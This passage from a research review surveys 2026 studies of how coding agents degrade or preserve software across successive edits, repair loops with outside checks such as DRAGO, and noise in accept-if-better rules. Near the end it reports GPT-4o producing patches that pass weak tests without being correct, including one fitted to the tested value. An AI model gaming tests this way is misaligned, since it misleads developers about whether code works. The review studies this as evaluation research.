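| GPT-5.4 | Plan first | 0.39 | 0.30 | 9.7% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0.46 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Habits to avoid | 0.42 | 0.31 | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Plan first | 0.55 | 0.40 | 8.2% |

Both prompts produced cleaner programs, but the programs still usually got worse from step to step. They passed fewer steps than before in five of the six cases and no more in the sixth. If complex functions had caused most of the failures, the cleaner programs should have passed more.

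The extra instructions may also have distracted the models from the requirements, so this test does not isolate the effect of structure. The results for the ordinary prompt come from each model's best run, which may exaggerate the drop.

### Code health and broken refactorings

*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence that clean code helps models. The study looked at refactoring, which should leave a program's behavior unchanged. It measured structure with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that falls when a file contains deep nesting, overly complex functions, duplicated code or similar problems. A file scoring 9 or more counts as healthy.

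Borg and Tornhill have a commercial interest in CodeHealth because they work for CodeScene, which sells it. *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026), a later paper on the same metric, declares Borg's job as a conflict of interest. The refactoring study's main outcome was whether contest tests still passed, which does not depend on the company's judgment.

The researchers selected 5,000 Python solutions to programming-contest problems, half healthy and half unhealthy. Each solution passed its tests, was 60 to 120 lines long and had at least one structural problem. The researchers asked six models to refactor the code for maintainability. They also gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, but did not let it run anything. To save money, they tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code on only 1,000 of the programs.

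Every program worked at the start, so the share that failed afterward is the damage rate β.

| Model | Damage rate, healthy code | Damage rate, unhealthy code |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.0 Small | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.3% | 59.4% |
| GLM-4 32B | 39.9% | 50.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 35.9% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 19.3% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.2% | 16.0% |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 | 3.8% | 5.2% |

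The five smaller models broke healthy code less often than unhealthy code, by 9 to 15 percentage points. For Sonnet, the difference was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 7.1 points in favor of healthy code to 1.6 points against it. The smaller sample could have hidden a real effect. Claude Code's difference was 1.4 points, also compatible with zero. It broke code at low rates partly because it made cautious edits, often only renaming variables and tidying the formatting.

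These differences do not show that poor structure caused the extra breakage, because the healthy and unhealthy programs differed in more than structure and often solved different problems. Hard problems tend to need more complicated solutions, and a model may break those because the algorithm is difficult to follow, even if the code is well organized. A stronger test would give the model two versions of the same program that differ only in structure.

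CodeHealth was also a weak predictor of whether refactoring an individual program would fail. Borg and colleagues trained decision trees to predict these failures from CodeHealth, program length and how predictable the code was to the model. CodeHealth was the most informative of the three, but the trees scored only 0.54 to 0.57, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The sample contained few programs with CodeHealth scores below 7, so the effect of very bad code is unknown.

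Unhealthy code also has more room for improvement. Sonnet raised the CodeHealth score and kept the tests passing for 69% of unhealthy programs, compared with 50% of healthy ones.

### The same task on human and agent code

*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) introduces CodeThread, a method that measures the effect of inherited code by giving an agent the same task from two starting points. The researchers took tasks from four existing benchmarks of real software projects. For each task, they removed the bodies of the functions that the agent would need to change, and an agent rewrote them from a description. They kept the rewritten code only if it passed all the project's existing tests and did not already solve the task. The same model then attempted the task twice, once starting from the developers' functions and once from the rewritten ones.

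To keep the comparison fair, the table covers only the 406 tasks for which all four models produced usable rewrites. The counts come from the published percentages.

| Model | Solved on developers' code | Solved on agent's code | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 216 | 191 | −6.2 |
| GPT-5 | 187 | 187 | 0 |
| GLM 4.7 | 212 | 173 | −9.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 217 | 192 | −6.2 |

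On average, agents' success rate was 5.5 percentage points lower when they built on agent-written code. GPT-5 showed no overall difference. It did slightly better on agent code in two benchmarks, slightly worse in a third, and 12.5 points worse in the fourth, FeatBench, where the gap was only two of 16 tasks. The largest drop was 13.1 points, for GLM on SWE-Bench Pro, whose tasks often span several files.

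The developers' code may have had two advantages. The projects are public, so the models may have seen the original functions in training, and developers working with those functions wrote the tests for the later task.

Patel and colleagues then looked for the cause in 405 cases where the same model succeeded from one starting point and failed from the other. They compared the inherited versions on four standard measures: cyclomatic complexity, a related measure that penalizes nesting, the number of operators and operands, and the number of statements. None predicted which version would lead to success, but the estimates were imprecise, so a moderate effect of structure remains possible.

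Changes to input checks and error handling were a better predictor. For example, the developers' function might raise an error when an attribute is missing, while the agent's version returns an empty value. When the agent's version differed in its input checks or error handling, the odds that only the developers' version led to success were 1.83 times as high (95% interval 1.15 to 2.92). The existing tests had not caught these differences.

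Even so, such changes explain only some of the failures. A language model reviewed the failures on agent code and linked 20.6% of them directly to a changed check or error that was still in the code, but most of the rest remain unexplained.

### Inherited test failures

The rewritten functions in CodeThread had to pass the existing tests, but agents on a real project often leave failures behind. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, included those failures in their benchmark, SWE-Maintain, which has 100 sequences of three real changes from the histories of 50 Python projects.

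Pan and colleagues tested five coding systems with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Agents attempted the second and third changes in each sequence both from code with the developers' earlier patches and from code with their own, making 1,996 paired attempts in total. The agents never saw the tests used for scoring.

Agents solved the new task 5.6 percentage points less often on their own code (95% interval 4.1 to 7.2). All ten combinations of system and model did worse on their own code. The gap was 4.0 points at the second change and 7.2 at the third, which suggests that it grows with successive changes. At the first change, where both starting points were identical, the difference was 1.8 points in the other direction, so ordinary variation between runs does not explain the later gap.

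The result depended heavily on whether the inherited code passed the tests for earlier changes. In the table, "fully solved" means the new task's tests and all earlier tests pass.

| Agent's inherited code | Paired attempts | Fully solved, developers' code | Fully solved, agent's code | Difference on the new task alone (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cases | 1,996 | 33.6% | 19.6% | −5.6 |
| Fails earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% | −7.6 |
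| Passes earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% | −1.4 |

In 68% of cases, the agent inherited code that already failed earlier tests. Agents almost never repaired these failures, unsurprisingly, since they were not asked to and could not see the tests. Because "fully solved" requires passing the earlier tests too, the drop from 23.7% to 1.9% partly follows from the definition. This definition does not affect the 7.6-point loss on the new task, which is measured without the earlier tests.

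Many of these inherited failures probably came from requirements the agent never met, rather than from working behavior it broke. Agents solved only about 43% of the first tasks, so most sequences contained a failure before the second task began. A low repair rate, as the term is used for single edits, can leave as many problems for later tasks as a high damage rate.

In one sequence of tasks, an agent's mistake in the first task led it to fail the second. The first task was to add a function that reads a patch (a description of code changes) from a string. Claude Code, running DeepSeek, split the string into lines and lost the characters that mark where each line ends, so the function failed its tests. The second task was to let another part of the program accept strings too. The agent solved this task when it started from the developers' code, but when it started from its own code, it copied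 the faulty line-splitting method and failed again.

When the inherited code passed the earlier tests, the disadvantage was indistinguishable from zero. Pan and colleagues excluded tasks that earlier changes had already solved and a few that could not be checked. Agents' rate of fully solving the remaining tasks was 2.7 points higher on their own code, with an interval from −0.5 to +6.1. They conclude that this result rules out a disadvantage of more than half a point. But on the new task alone, the estimate was −1.1 points, with an interval from −3.8 to +1.6, so a small disadvantage is possible.

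This result seems to conflict with CodeThread, where agents did worse even though the inherited code passed its tests. But in CodeThread, the next task required changes to the same functions the agent had rewritten, so any hidden difference in behavior was likely to matter. In SWE-Maintain, the next change often involved other functions, and 55 of the 200 later changes had no functional connection to the earlier ones. CodeThread's models were also older.

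In a second sequence from SWE-Maintain, an edit passed its tests but caused failures later. Claude Code had to make a scheduling library work with Python 3, which no longer has the function `xrange`. The developers defined a replacement for the whole file. The agent changed only the places that the task used, and its version passed the tests for that task and the next. Later code from the project's history relied on the developers' replacement, so 8 of 10 tests failed on the third task. This comparison unfairly favors the developers' version, since their colleagues wrote the later code to fit it. But an agent on a shared project faces the same problem whenever other people's code relies on a convention the agent did not follow.

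Sequences of three changes may also understate the harm over months of work. *SWE-Milestone* (2026) tests agents on longer sequences, and Orlanski and colleagues report that pass rates on it fell from 80% to 38% when agents built on their own code.

### Pull requests and reverts at one company

If agents' changes were quickly making software worse, we might expect companies that rely on agents to undo more of those changes. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, looked for this at a mid-sized software company. They analyzed 196,212 *pull requests*, which are proposed changes that others can review before they join the main code, from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling each engineer's output with AI.

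Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, a factor of 2.09. He et al. attribute a factor of about 1.5 to each developer's own use of AI, and cannot determine how much of the rest was due to AI. By the end of that period, the company labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written.

The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reverts are a weak measure of damage for several reasons:

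- **Someone has to find the fault.** The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review expanded to fill the gap, but a fault that nobody notices never leads to a revert.
- **Developers often fix faults instead of undoing the change.** Reverting becomes harder once other code depends on the change. According to the researchers' model, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer grew 2.6 times with AI use, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests.
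- **A stable share can hide a growing number.** By the same model, each developer's reverts grew 1.4 times. The share fell only because other pull requests grew faster.
- **Some damage causes no immediate failure.** Nobody is likely to revert working code because it contains a 240-line function or handles a missing value differently.

The growth in bug fixes is not clear evidence of damage either. Developers may have used AI to clear a backlog of old bugs. The researchers also identified fixes mainly from titles, which AI tools write in a more regular style, so fixes may have become easier to detect. After opening an AI-written pull request, a developer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository within a week, but also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, apparently because they were more active overall.

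In one study, AI use was associated with a 44% increase in pull requests in repositories created since 2022. The increase in older repositories was 12%, too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Older code may be less orderly and therefore harder for agents to change, but the study did not measure the repositories' structure, and the newer ones also used more modern technology.

### Structure or preserved behavior

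Whether an edit preserves existing behavior predicts the success of the next change better than the code's structure does. In SWE-Maintain, agents did about as well on their own code as on the developers' code when earlier tests passed, and clearly worse when those tests failed. In CodeThread, changes to error handling predicted failure, while four standard measures of structure did not. In SlopCodeBench, instructions that halved structural erosion did not increase the number of steps that passed.

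Structure may still affect whether an edit preserves behavior in the first place. The lower damage rates on healthy code suggest this, at least for smaller models. In SWE-Maintain, among inherited versions that passed earlier tests, those with simpler changed code were also more likely to lead to success on tasks that the agent had failed when starting from the developers' code. This evidence is weak because there were only 53 such successes.

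None of these experiments tested modularity on its own. The SAT solver and traffic-signal experiments changed the module boundaries directly, but they changed other things at the same time. Cyclomatic complexity and CodeHealth mostly measure the code inside functions and files, and a program can have short, simple functions that all depend on the same hidden data. A low complexity score is therefore poor evidence that an agent can edit one part of a program without affecting the rest.

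Preserved behavior has a similar weakness as a measure, because researchers can check only the behavior their tests cover. The altered error handling in CodeThread and the scheduling library's missing `xrange` both passed the tests that existed at the time. Pan and colleagues recommend that agents run the tests for all earlier tasks before they finish a new one. Their agents could not see those tests, so the experiment did not measure how many inherited failures the agents would have repaired if they had.

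## Repair loops with an outside check

In blind bug fixing, only the model evaluated its edits. A repair loop can instead use an *outside check*, a program that looks for faults in the current version and helps determine whether an edited version replaces it.

Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis*, compared the two kinds of judge directly. The models in their study wrote formal specifications, not ordinary programs. The models translated logic, scheduling and planning problems from English into a formal language, and a separate program, the solver, computed the answers. If a translation gets a rule wrong or leaves one out, the solver often still runs but solves a different problem. Of 1,495 wrong first drafts, 1,230 (82%) ran without an error.

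In one set-up, *self-review*, the model listed the faults it saw in its own draft and then rewrote it. In the other, the same model still wrote the new version, but a system called DRAGO used fixed rules to find the faults and screen the rewrite. Neither set-up used a reference solution. Self-review broke 1,006 of the 8,559 specifications that started out correct, or 11.8%. DRAGO broke 110 of 8,528, or 1.3%. The counts seem to cover only the logic and planning problems, because the saved runs for the remaining type, constraint problems such as scheduling, do not record which first drafts were correct.

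DRAGO also repaired more, so its low damage rate can't be explained by it rarely changing anything. The table shows results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on two sets of logic problems.

| Problems | Judge | Correct drafts broken | Share of all drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | Self-review | 7.7% | 12.7% |
| FOLIO | DRAGO | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| ProverQA-hard | Self-review | 9.4% | 4.1% |
| ProverQA-hard | DRAGO | 1.2% | 13.1% |

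On the planning problems, self-review repaired more specifications than DRAGO did (159 versus 104, across all four models). But it also broke 254, while DRAGO broke 12.

### How DRAGO finds faults

DRAGO uses three kinds of check:

- **Contract checks** compare the specification with the required format, such as the names it may use and the number of arguments each one takes.
- **Solver probes** run the solver again on altered versions of the specification to locate the cause of a failure.
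- **Alignment checks** extract facts from the English text by fixed rules, such as the number of objects, and compare them with the specification.

One specification, for the puzzle in which a farmer must ferry a wolf, a goat and a cabbage across a river, required eight crossings and made the boat change sides each time. Eight crossings bring the boat back to where it started, but the specification also required it to end on the far shore. The solver reported only that no solution existed. DRAGO removed one block of rules at a time and found that the problem became solvable only without the block that made the boat alternate. This result pointed the model to the number of steps. Eight stages have only seven crossings between them, and once the model corrected the count, the solver found a solution.

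Self-review did worse on a similar fault in a bus schedule. The specification required a driver for work items 1 to 24, but the items in the data were numbered 0 to 23, with 0 as a placeholder. The model treated the 0 as bad data, and its rewrite was still unsolvable. DRAGO traced the conflict to the coverage rule and reported the actual range of numbers, which was enough for the model to fix it.

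After each rewrite, DRAGO runs its checks again. If *w* is the total weight of the serious faults it finds, it keeps the rewrite only if

*w*(rewrite) < *w*(current version).

The rewrite must also run, keep the required format and not make the problem easier, for example by dropping a goal. Since *w* falls with every accepted rewrite and cannot go below zero, the loop cannot cycle as blind bug fixing did. The gate still relies partly on the model's judgment, because on logic problems some changes of answer also need support from a second specification, which the model writes from scratch.

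### Diagnosis and the acceptance gate

DRAGO's diagnosis produces many false alarms. On the logic problems that the two Claude models translated, it flagged 95.3% of the wrong drafts but also 42.6% of the correct ones. Many of the false alarms probably involve problems whose correct answer is "uncertain", because DRAGO treats an undecided conclusion as a possible fault. Self-review flagged 100% of the wrong drafts and 90.6% of the correct ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. When a false alarm led to a rewrite that would have broken a correct draft, DRAGO's gate rejected the rewrite 94.6% of the time.

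Vaccarino and colleagues also tested the diagnosis and the gate separately. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of their 20 combinations of model and problem set.

| Problems and model | First draft | Self-review | Self-review with gate | DRAGO without gate | DRAGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (ProverQA-hard), Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77.1 | 74.4 | 71.4 | 77.0 | 89.4 |
| Logic (ProverQA-hard), Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.2 | 74.1 | 72.6 | 83.0 | 90.3 |
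| Planning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.7 | 70.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 80.0 |
| Constraints (Text2Zinc), Gemma 4 31B | 20.4 | 38.7 | 42.7 | 52.7 | 56.5 |
| Constraints (Text2Zinc), Qwen3-Coder 30B | 12.0 | 22.2 | 26.4 | 23.1 | 19.8 |

Adding the gate to self-review raised accuracy by only 1.1 points on average over all 20 combinations. With the gate in place, replacing self-review with DRAGO's diagnosis added another 7.1 points. A gate can only reject bad rewrites, so it helps little if the diagnosis is poor. But a good diagnosis may not be enough without a gate, since DRAGO without its gate broke about as many specifications as it repaired for Haiku on ProverQA-hard.

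The last row is the only one of the 20 combinations in which plain self-review beat DRAGO. Vaccarino and colleagues suggest that Qwen's drafts were too far from correct for targeted repairs to help. Another possible reason, based on the break-even condition, is that only 12% of those drafts were correct, so careless rewriting could break few of them. Self-review also raised accuracy for the other three models on constraint problems, where many first drafts did not run and the solver's error messages were useful.

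A model's self-checks can help elsewhere too. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models divided their reasoning into separate steps, looked for the faulty one and restarted from there. They corrected 10.8% of their wrong answers and made 3.9% of their right ones wrong. By the break-even condition, this improves accuracy as long as fewer than about 73% of the answers are already right.

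DRAGO's main weakness is that it can fail to detect a missing rule. One logic problem listed six types of wild turkey and ruled out five of them for a turkey named Tom. The specification included the rule that each type is a wild turkey, but not the rule that every wild turkey belongs to one of the six types. The solver therefore could not conclude that Tom was the sixth type and returned "uncertain", and no check identified the missing rule.

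Vaccarino and colleagues also had to write separate checks for each formal language, after studying typical failures. Some similar checks already exist for ordinary code. Compilers and type checkers enforce a contract, and reverting one block of a patch at a time, as Goel and colleagues did, resembles a solver probe. But a working program rarely comes with a complete formal specification.

### Feedback that lists the valid options

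An outside check can report a fault in more or less detail. *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) used 50 small text games to test how much this detail matters. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and a validator ran it in the game. If a command was invalid, the model received feedback and tried again, with at most four attempts in all. The table shows the number of games won.

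| Feedback after an invalid command | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| The game's error message | 14 | 8 |
| Location of the command and the command itself | 18 | 9 |
| The same plus valid commands, in prose | 35 | 29 |
| The same plus valid commands, in labeled fields | 36 | 29 |

The success rate rose from the first row to the last by 44 percentage points for Qwen and 42 for Llama. Nearly all the gain came from the list of valid commands. The location added little, probably because the error message already gave the command's number and the prompt included the rejected plan. Labeled fields worked about as well as prose.

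In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The full feedback listed 12 valid commands, including one to take the spork from the chest. The model replaced "open chest" with a command to examine the chest, and the new plan won.

Extra attempts did not make up for the lack of this information. On a subset of 15 games, Qwen had four wins and Llama had two when given only the error message, whether they had four attempts or eight.

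Code repair probably would not show a gain this large. These games needed only a short sequence of commands, so a list of 12 valid ones often nearly revealed the next step. A failed software test can report the expected output, but not the edits needed to produce it. Ray and Goyal also tried 15 short Python tasks with one visible test each. Qwen's first answers all passed their visible tests, so the feedback was never used, although one answer failed the hidden tests.

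Some parts of programming have a list of valid options, such as the functions in a library or the allowed values of a setting. *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (Ho, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug that required a class from the project that was not shown in the prompt. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used classes that did not exist, and nearly all of its 50 or so attempts failed to compile. A list of the real classes might have helped, though nobody tested this.

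Specific information seems to help with code more generally. Ho and colleagues studied 200 regression bugs, in which a change to a Java or Python project had broken something that used to work. GPT-4o correctly repaired 24 of them when given the faulty function and the test failures, and 39 when also given the change that had caused the bug.

Two other studies suggest that the gains can be smaller than they look. In *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops* (2026), error messages and details of failed tests helped four models solve more of 32 hard problems, with larger gains for the two reasoning models. The study compared these results with a single attempt, so some of the gain may come from the extra tries. *Falsification, Not Exposure* (2026) accounted for this by comparing repair with fresh attempts, using small code models. Showing a model its failed program again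 made it less successful than starting over. Adding facts from running the program made up for that loss but gave no overall gain over fresh attempts.

### Extra feedback that hurts small models

More information can also make a model's decisions worse. Yang, Leitner and Burke (2025), in *Feedback-Induced Performance Decline in LLM-Based Decision-Making*, had two small models steer an agent through a grid to a goal, one move at a time. The prompt at first contained a description of the task and the current position, and the researchers then added more material in stages. The table shows the percentage of 100 games in which the agent reached the goal within 100 steps.

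| Prompt (each row adds to the one above) | Llama 3.1 8B, small grid | Llama 3.1 8B, large grid | Qwen2.5 1.5B, small grid | Qwen2.5 1.5B, large grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task and position | 98 | 98 | 80 | 100 |
| Request to reason step by step | 98 | 94 | 92 | 97 |
| Results of earlier moves | 96 | 64 | 0 | 82 |
| Reward for each move | 93 | 63 | 63 | 89 |
| Total reward so far | 95 | 79 | 61 | 99 |
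| Model's summary of its own strategy | 33 | 0 | 88 | 69 |

The decline is uneven. Qwen fell to zero on the small grid when the prompt included the results of earlier moves, but recovered to 88% by the last row. For Llama, the most harmful addition by far was its summary of its own strategy. It failed every game on both grids when Yang and colleagues added only this summary to the basic prompt, but still won 96% and 83% of games when they added only the total reward.

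Both models are small, date from 2024, and did not edit programs, so the result is weak evidence of how a current coding agent would respond to a test report. The feedback also described past moves without identifying a mistake or a better choice. The result is still a reason to test whether each addition to a prompt helps, since the effect of diagnostic feedback in the traffic-signal searches also depended on its content.

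### Noise in an accept-if-better rule

DRAGO's rules return the same findings whenever they run on the same specification. Many evaluators are noisier, because running times vary and the results of games and training runs depend partly on chance. With a noisy evaluator, a loop that accepts any edit with a better score will sometimes accept a harmful one.

Suppose an edit lowers a program's true score by *c*, and each run adds independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The evaluator runs the incumbent and the edited program *n* times each and compares the averages. Each average has variance σ²/*n*, so the measured difference *D* has

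mean −*c* and variance 2σ²/*n*.

The rule accepts the edit if *D* > 0, which happens with probability

P(accept) = Φ(−(*c*/σ)√(*n*/2)),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. For an edit that costs 0.5σ, one run each gives Φ(−0.35), or 36%. With 16 runs each, it is Φ(−1.41), or 8%.

Choosing the best of many edits, as in HERO's search over combinations, also favors lucky scores. The largest of 20 standard normal values averages about 1.87, so the best of 20 edits with no effect will appear, on average, about 1.87σ/√*n* better than the current version.

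| Runs of each program | Chance of accepting an edit that costs 0.5σ | Apparent gain of the best of 20 edits with no effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 1.87σ |
| 4 | 24% | 0.93σ |
| 16 | 8% | 0.47σ |
| 64 | 0.2% | 0.23σ |

Small losses take many runs to detect. Keeping the chance of accepting a harmful edit at 5% takes about 22 runs of each program if the edit lowers performance by 0.5σ, but about 540 if it lowers performance by 0.1σ.

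A lucky score can also block later improvements. Suppose a useless edit wins with a score 1.87σ above its true value, and the loop stores that score as the one to beat. A later edit that raises the program's true score by σ has only a 19% chance of beating it in a single run. If the loop reran the current best program for each comparison, the chance would be 76%.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured this kind of bias in loops that rewrote a model's instructions instead of code. In each round, the model proposed four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of questions. The final score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions when the fixed set had 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points higher when it had 256.

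The bias matters most when the starting version is already good. In four runs on each of two tasks, Qwen3.5-4B started from a competent instruction and used 16 questions to choose among rewrites. The average gains measured within the loops were 12.5 and 14.1 points, but accuracy on the held-out questions fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

### Repeated runs, fresh tests and margins

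The first remedy is to repeat runs, especially when the possible gain is small compared with the noise. Fu and colleagues describe a choice between testing more combinations of edits and testing the promising ones more reliably. A loop can run every edit a few times and keep most of its runs for the ones that score best.

The winner then needs to be evaluated again, without reusing the scores that selected it. The noise in the new score is independent of the selection, so the new score is unbiased. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 new questions, which cost a tenth as much as the search. This removed the bias from the reported gain, though a single estimate was still typically off by about 6 points.

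Repeating runs on the same cases cannot correct for unrepresentative cases, as the gap between public and private contest scores shows. Correcting for them requires a held-out test with different cases. *OptiArena* (2026), a benchmark in which models improve game-playing programs, fixes its selection rule in advance and chooses a program using only development results. It then runs the chosen program on held-out and stress tests. Anyone who uses those results to choose again needs another held-out test.

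A stricter acceptance rule is a less certain remedy. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) tested loops in which Qwen3-4B revised an already strong prompt for six kinds of mathematical task. When any measured gain was enough, the loops accepted 120 edits over ten runs, of which 54 brought no gain on a larger test. When a gain of at least one standard error was required, they accepted 39, of which 9 brought no gain. The final improvement was about the same under both rules (0.034 compared with 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1). But the score fell noticeably at some point in seven of the ten runs under the looser rule, and in none under the stricter one.

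Hu and Tang found that none of the stricter rules they tried produced better final results than accepting any gain, and requiring a conventional significance test lost much of the improvement on one task. The two studies are compatible. A margin mostly keeps bad versions out of use along the way, which matters if each accepted version goes straight to users. If only the final version matters, a larger test may help more, as it raised the final gains on one of the two tasks in Hu and Tang's study.

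An average can also rise while a program gets worse at part of its work. In other runs by Hamm and Zhang, one edit raised the average from 0.39 to 0.61 while accuracy on simple geometry fell from 0.29 to 0.08. Losses this large occurred in 13 of 30 runs that checked only the average. All of them had disappeared by the end of the run, so a test of the final prompt would have missed them.

Comparing each new version with the original limits the total loss in each category. If each version is compared only with the previous one, small losses can add up. For example, if every edit may lower a category by 0.05, ten edits can lower it by 0.5 without failing a check. In Hamm and Zhang's simulations with strong conflicts between categories, checks against the previous version allowed a large loss in 20% to 58% of runs, compared with under 1% for checks against the original. Applying this to software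 requires keeping the starting version's results for each group of tests, as well as the latest overall score.

### Checks that mislead

Some errors in a check are systematic. Vaccarino and colleagues found that the text of half the problems in one group of planning problems contradicted the reference solutions. A faulty template had reversed the directions between tiles and produced sentences such as "The robot is at tile robot1". Every model scored zero on the 58 affected problems in the sample. After the team corrected the text, Haiku solved 52 on its first attempt and Sonnet solved 49. In a repair loop, false failures like these can prompt a model to change work that was already correct. *ExeCRE* (2026) identifies the same risk in loops that compare a program with unreliable reference code.

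The opposite error is to accept a bad edit. Optimizing against an evaluator can exploit its flaws, so that the score rises while the program gets no better or even worse. Ho and colleagues' results suggest that feedback from tests can have this effect. Without feedback, GPT-4o produced patches that passed the tests for 35 of 150 Java bugs, and 13 of those patches were correct. When it received test results and could try again, 60 patches passed, but only 18 were correct.

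One of the wrong patches replaced a numerical constant. The code wrote a fraction of a second into a timestamp, starting from position `30 - (9 - nanoSize)`, and the correct fix was to change 30 to 29. GPT-4o replaced the whole expression with the length of the buffer, which gives the right position only when `nanoSize` is 9, the value the test happened to use.

Ho and colleagues also sorted 59 failed repairs by cause. The model had misdiagnosed the bug in 26, lacked necessary information in 12, and produced a wrong patch that weak tests failed to catch in 14. The other seven were *over-repairs*, in which the model changed much more than the bug required.

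In one over-repair, the program decoded messages containing a device's time and status. It could crash when a message ended early, because it tried to read a missing two-byte status. The correct fix was a single guard, a check that two bytes remained before the program read the status. GPT-4o instead added six guards around four different reads.

One of the extra guards protected the four-byte device time, which comes just before the status. If only two or three bytes are left, this guard skips the time but leaves its bytes in place. The next guard passes because at least two bytes remain, and the program reads them as the status. It then records a wrong status with no sign of an error. Without the extra guard, the program would presumably have stopped at the incomplete time.

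The patch passed every test because none of them contained a message cut off in the middle of the device time. Adding one such test would have revealed the fault, but running the existing tests more often would not have.
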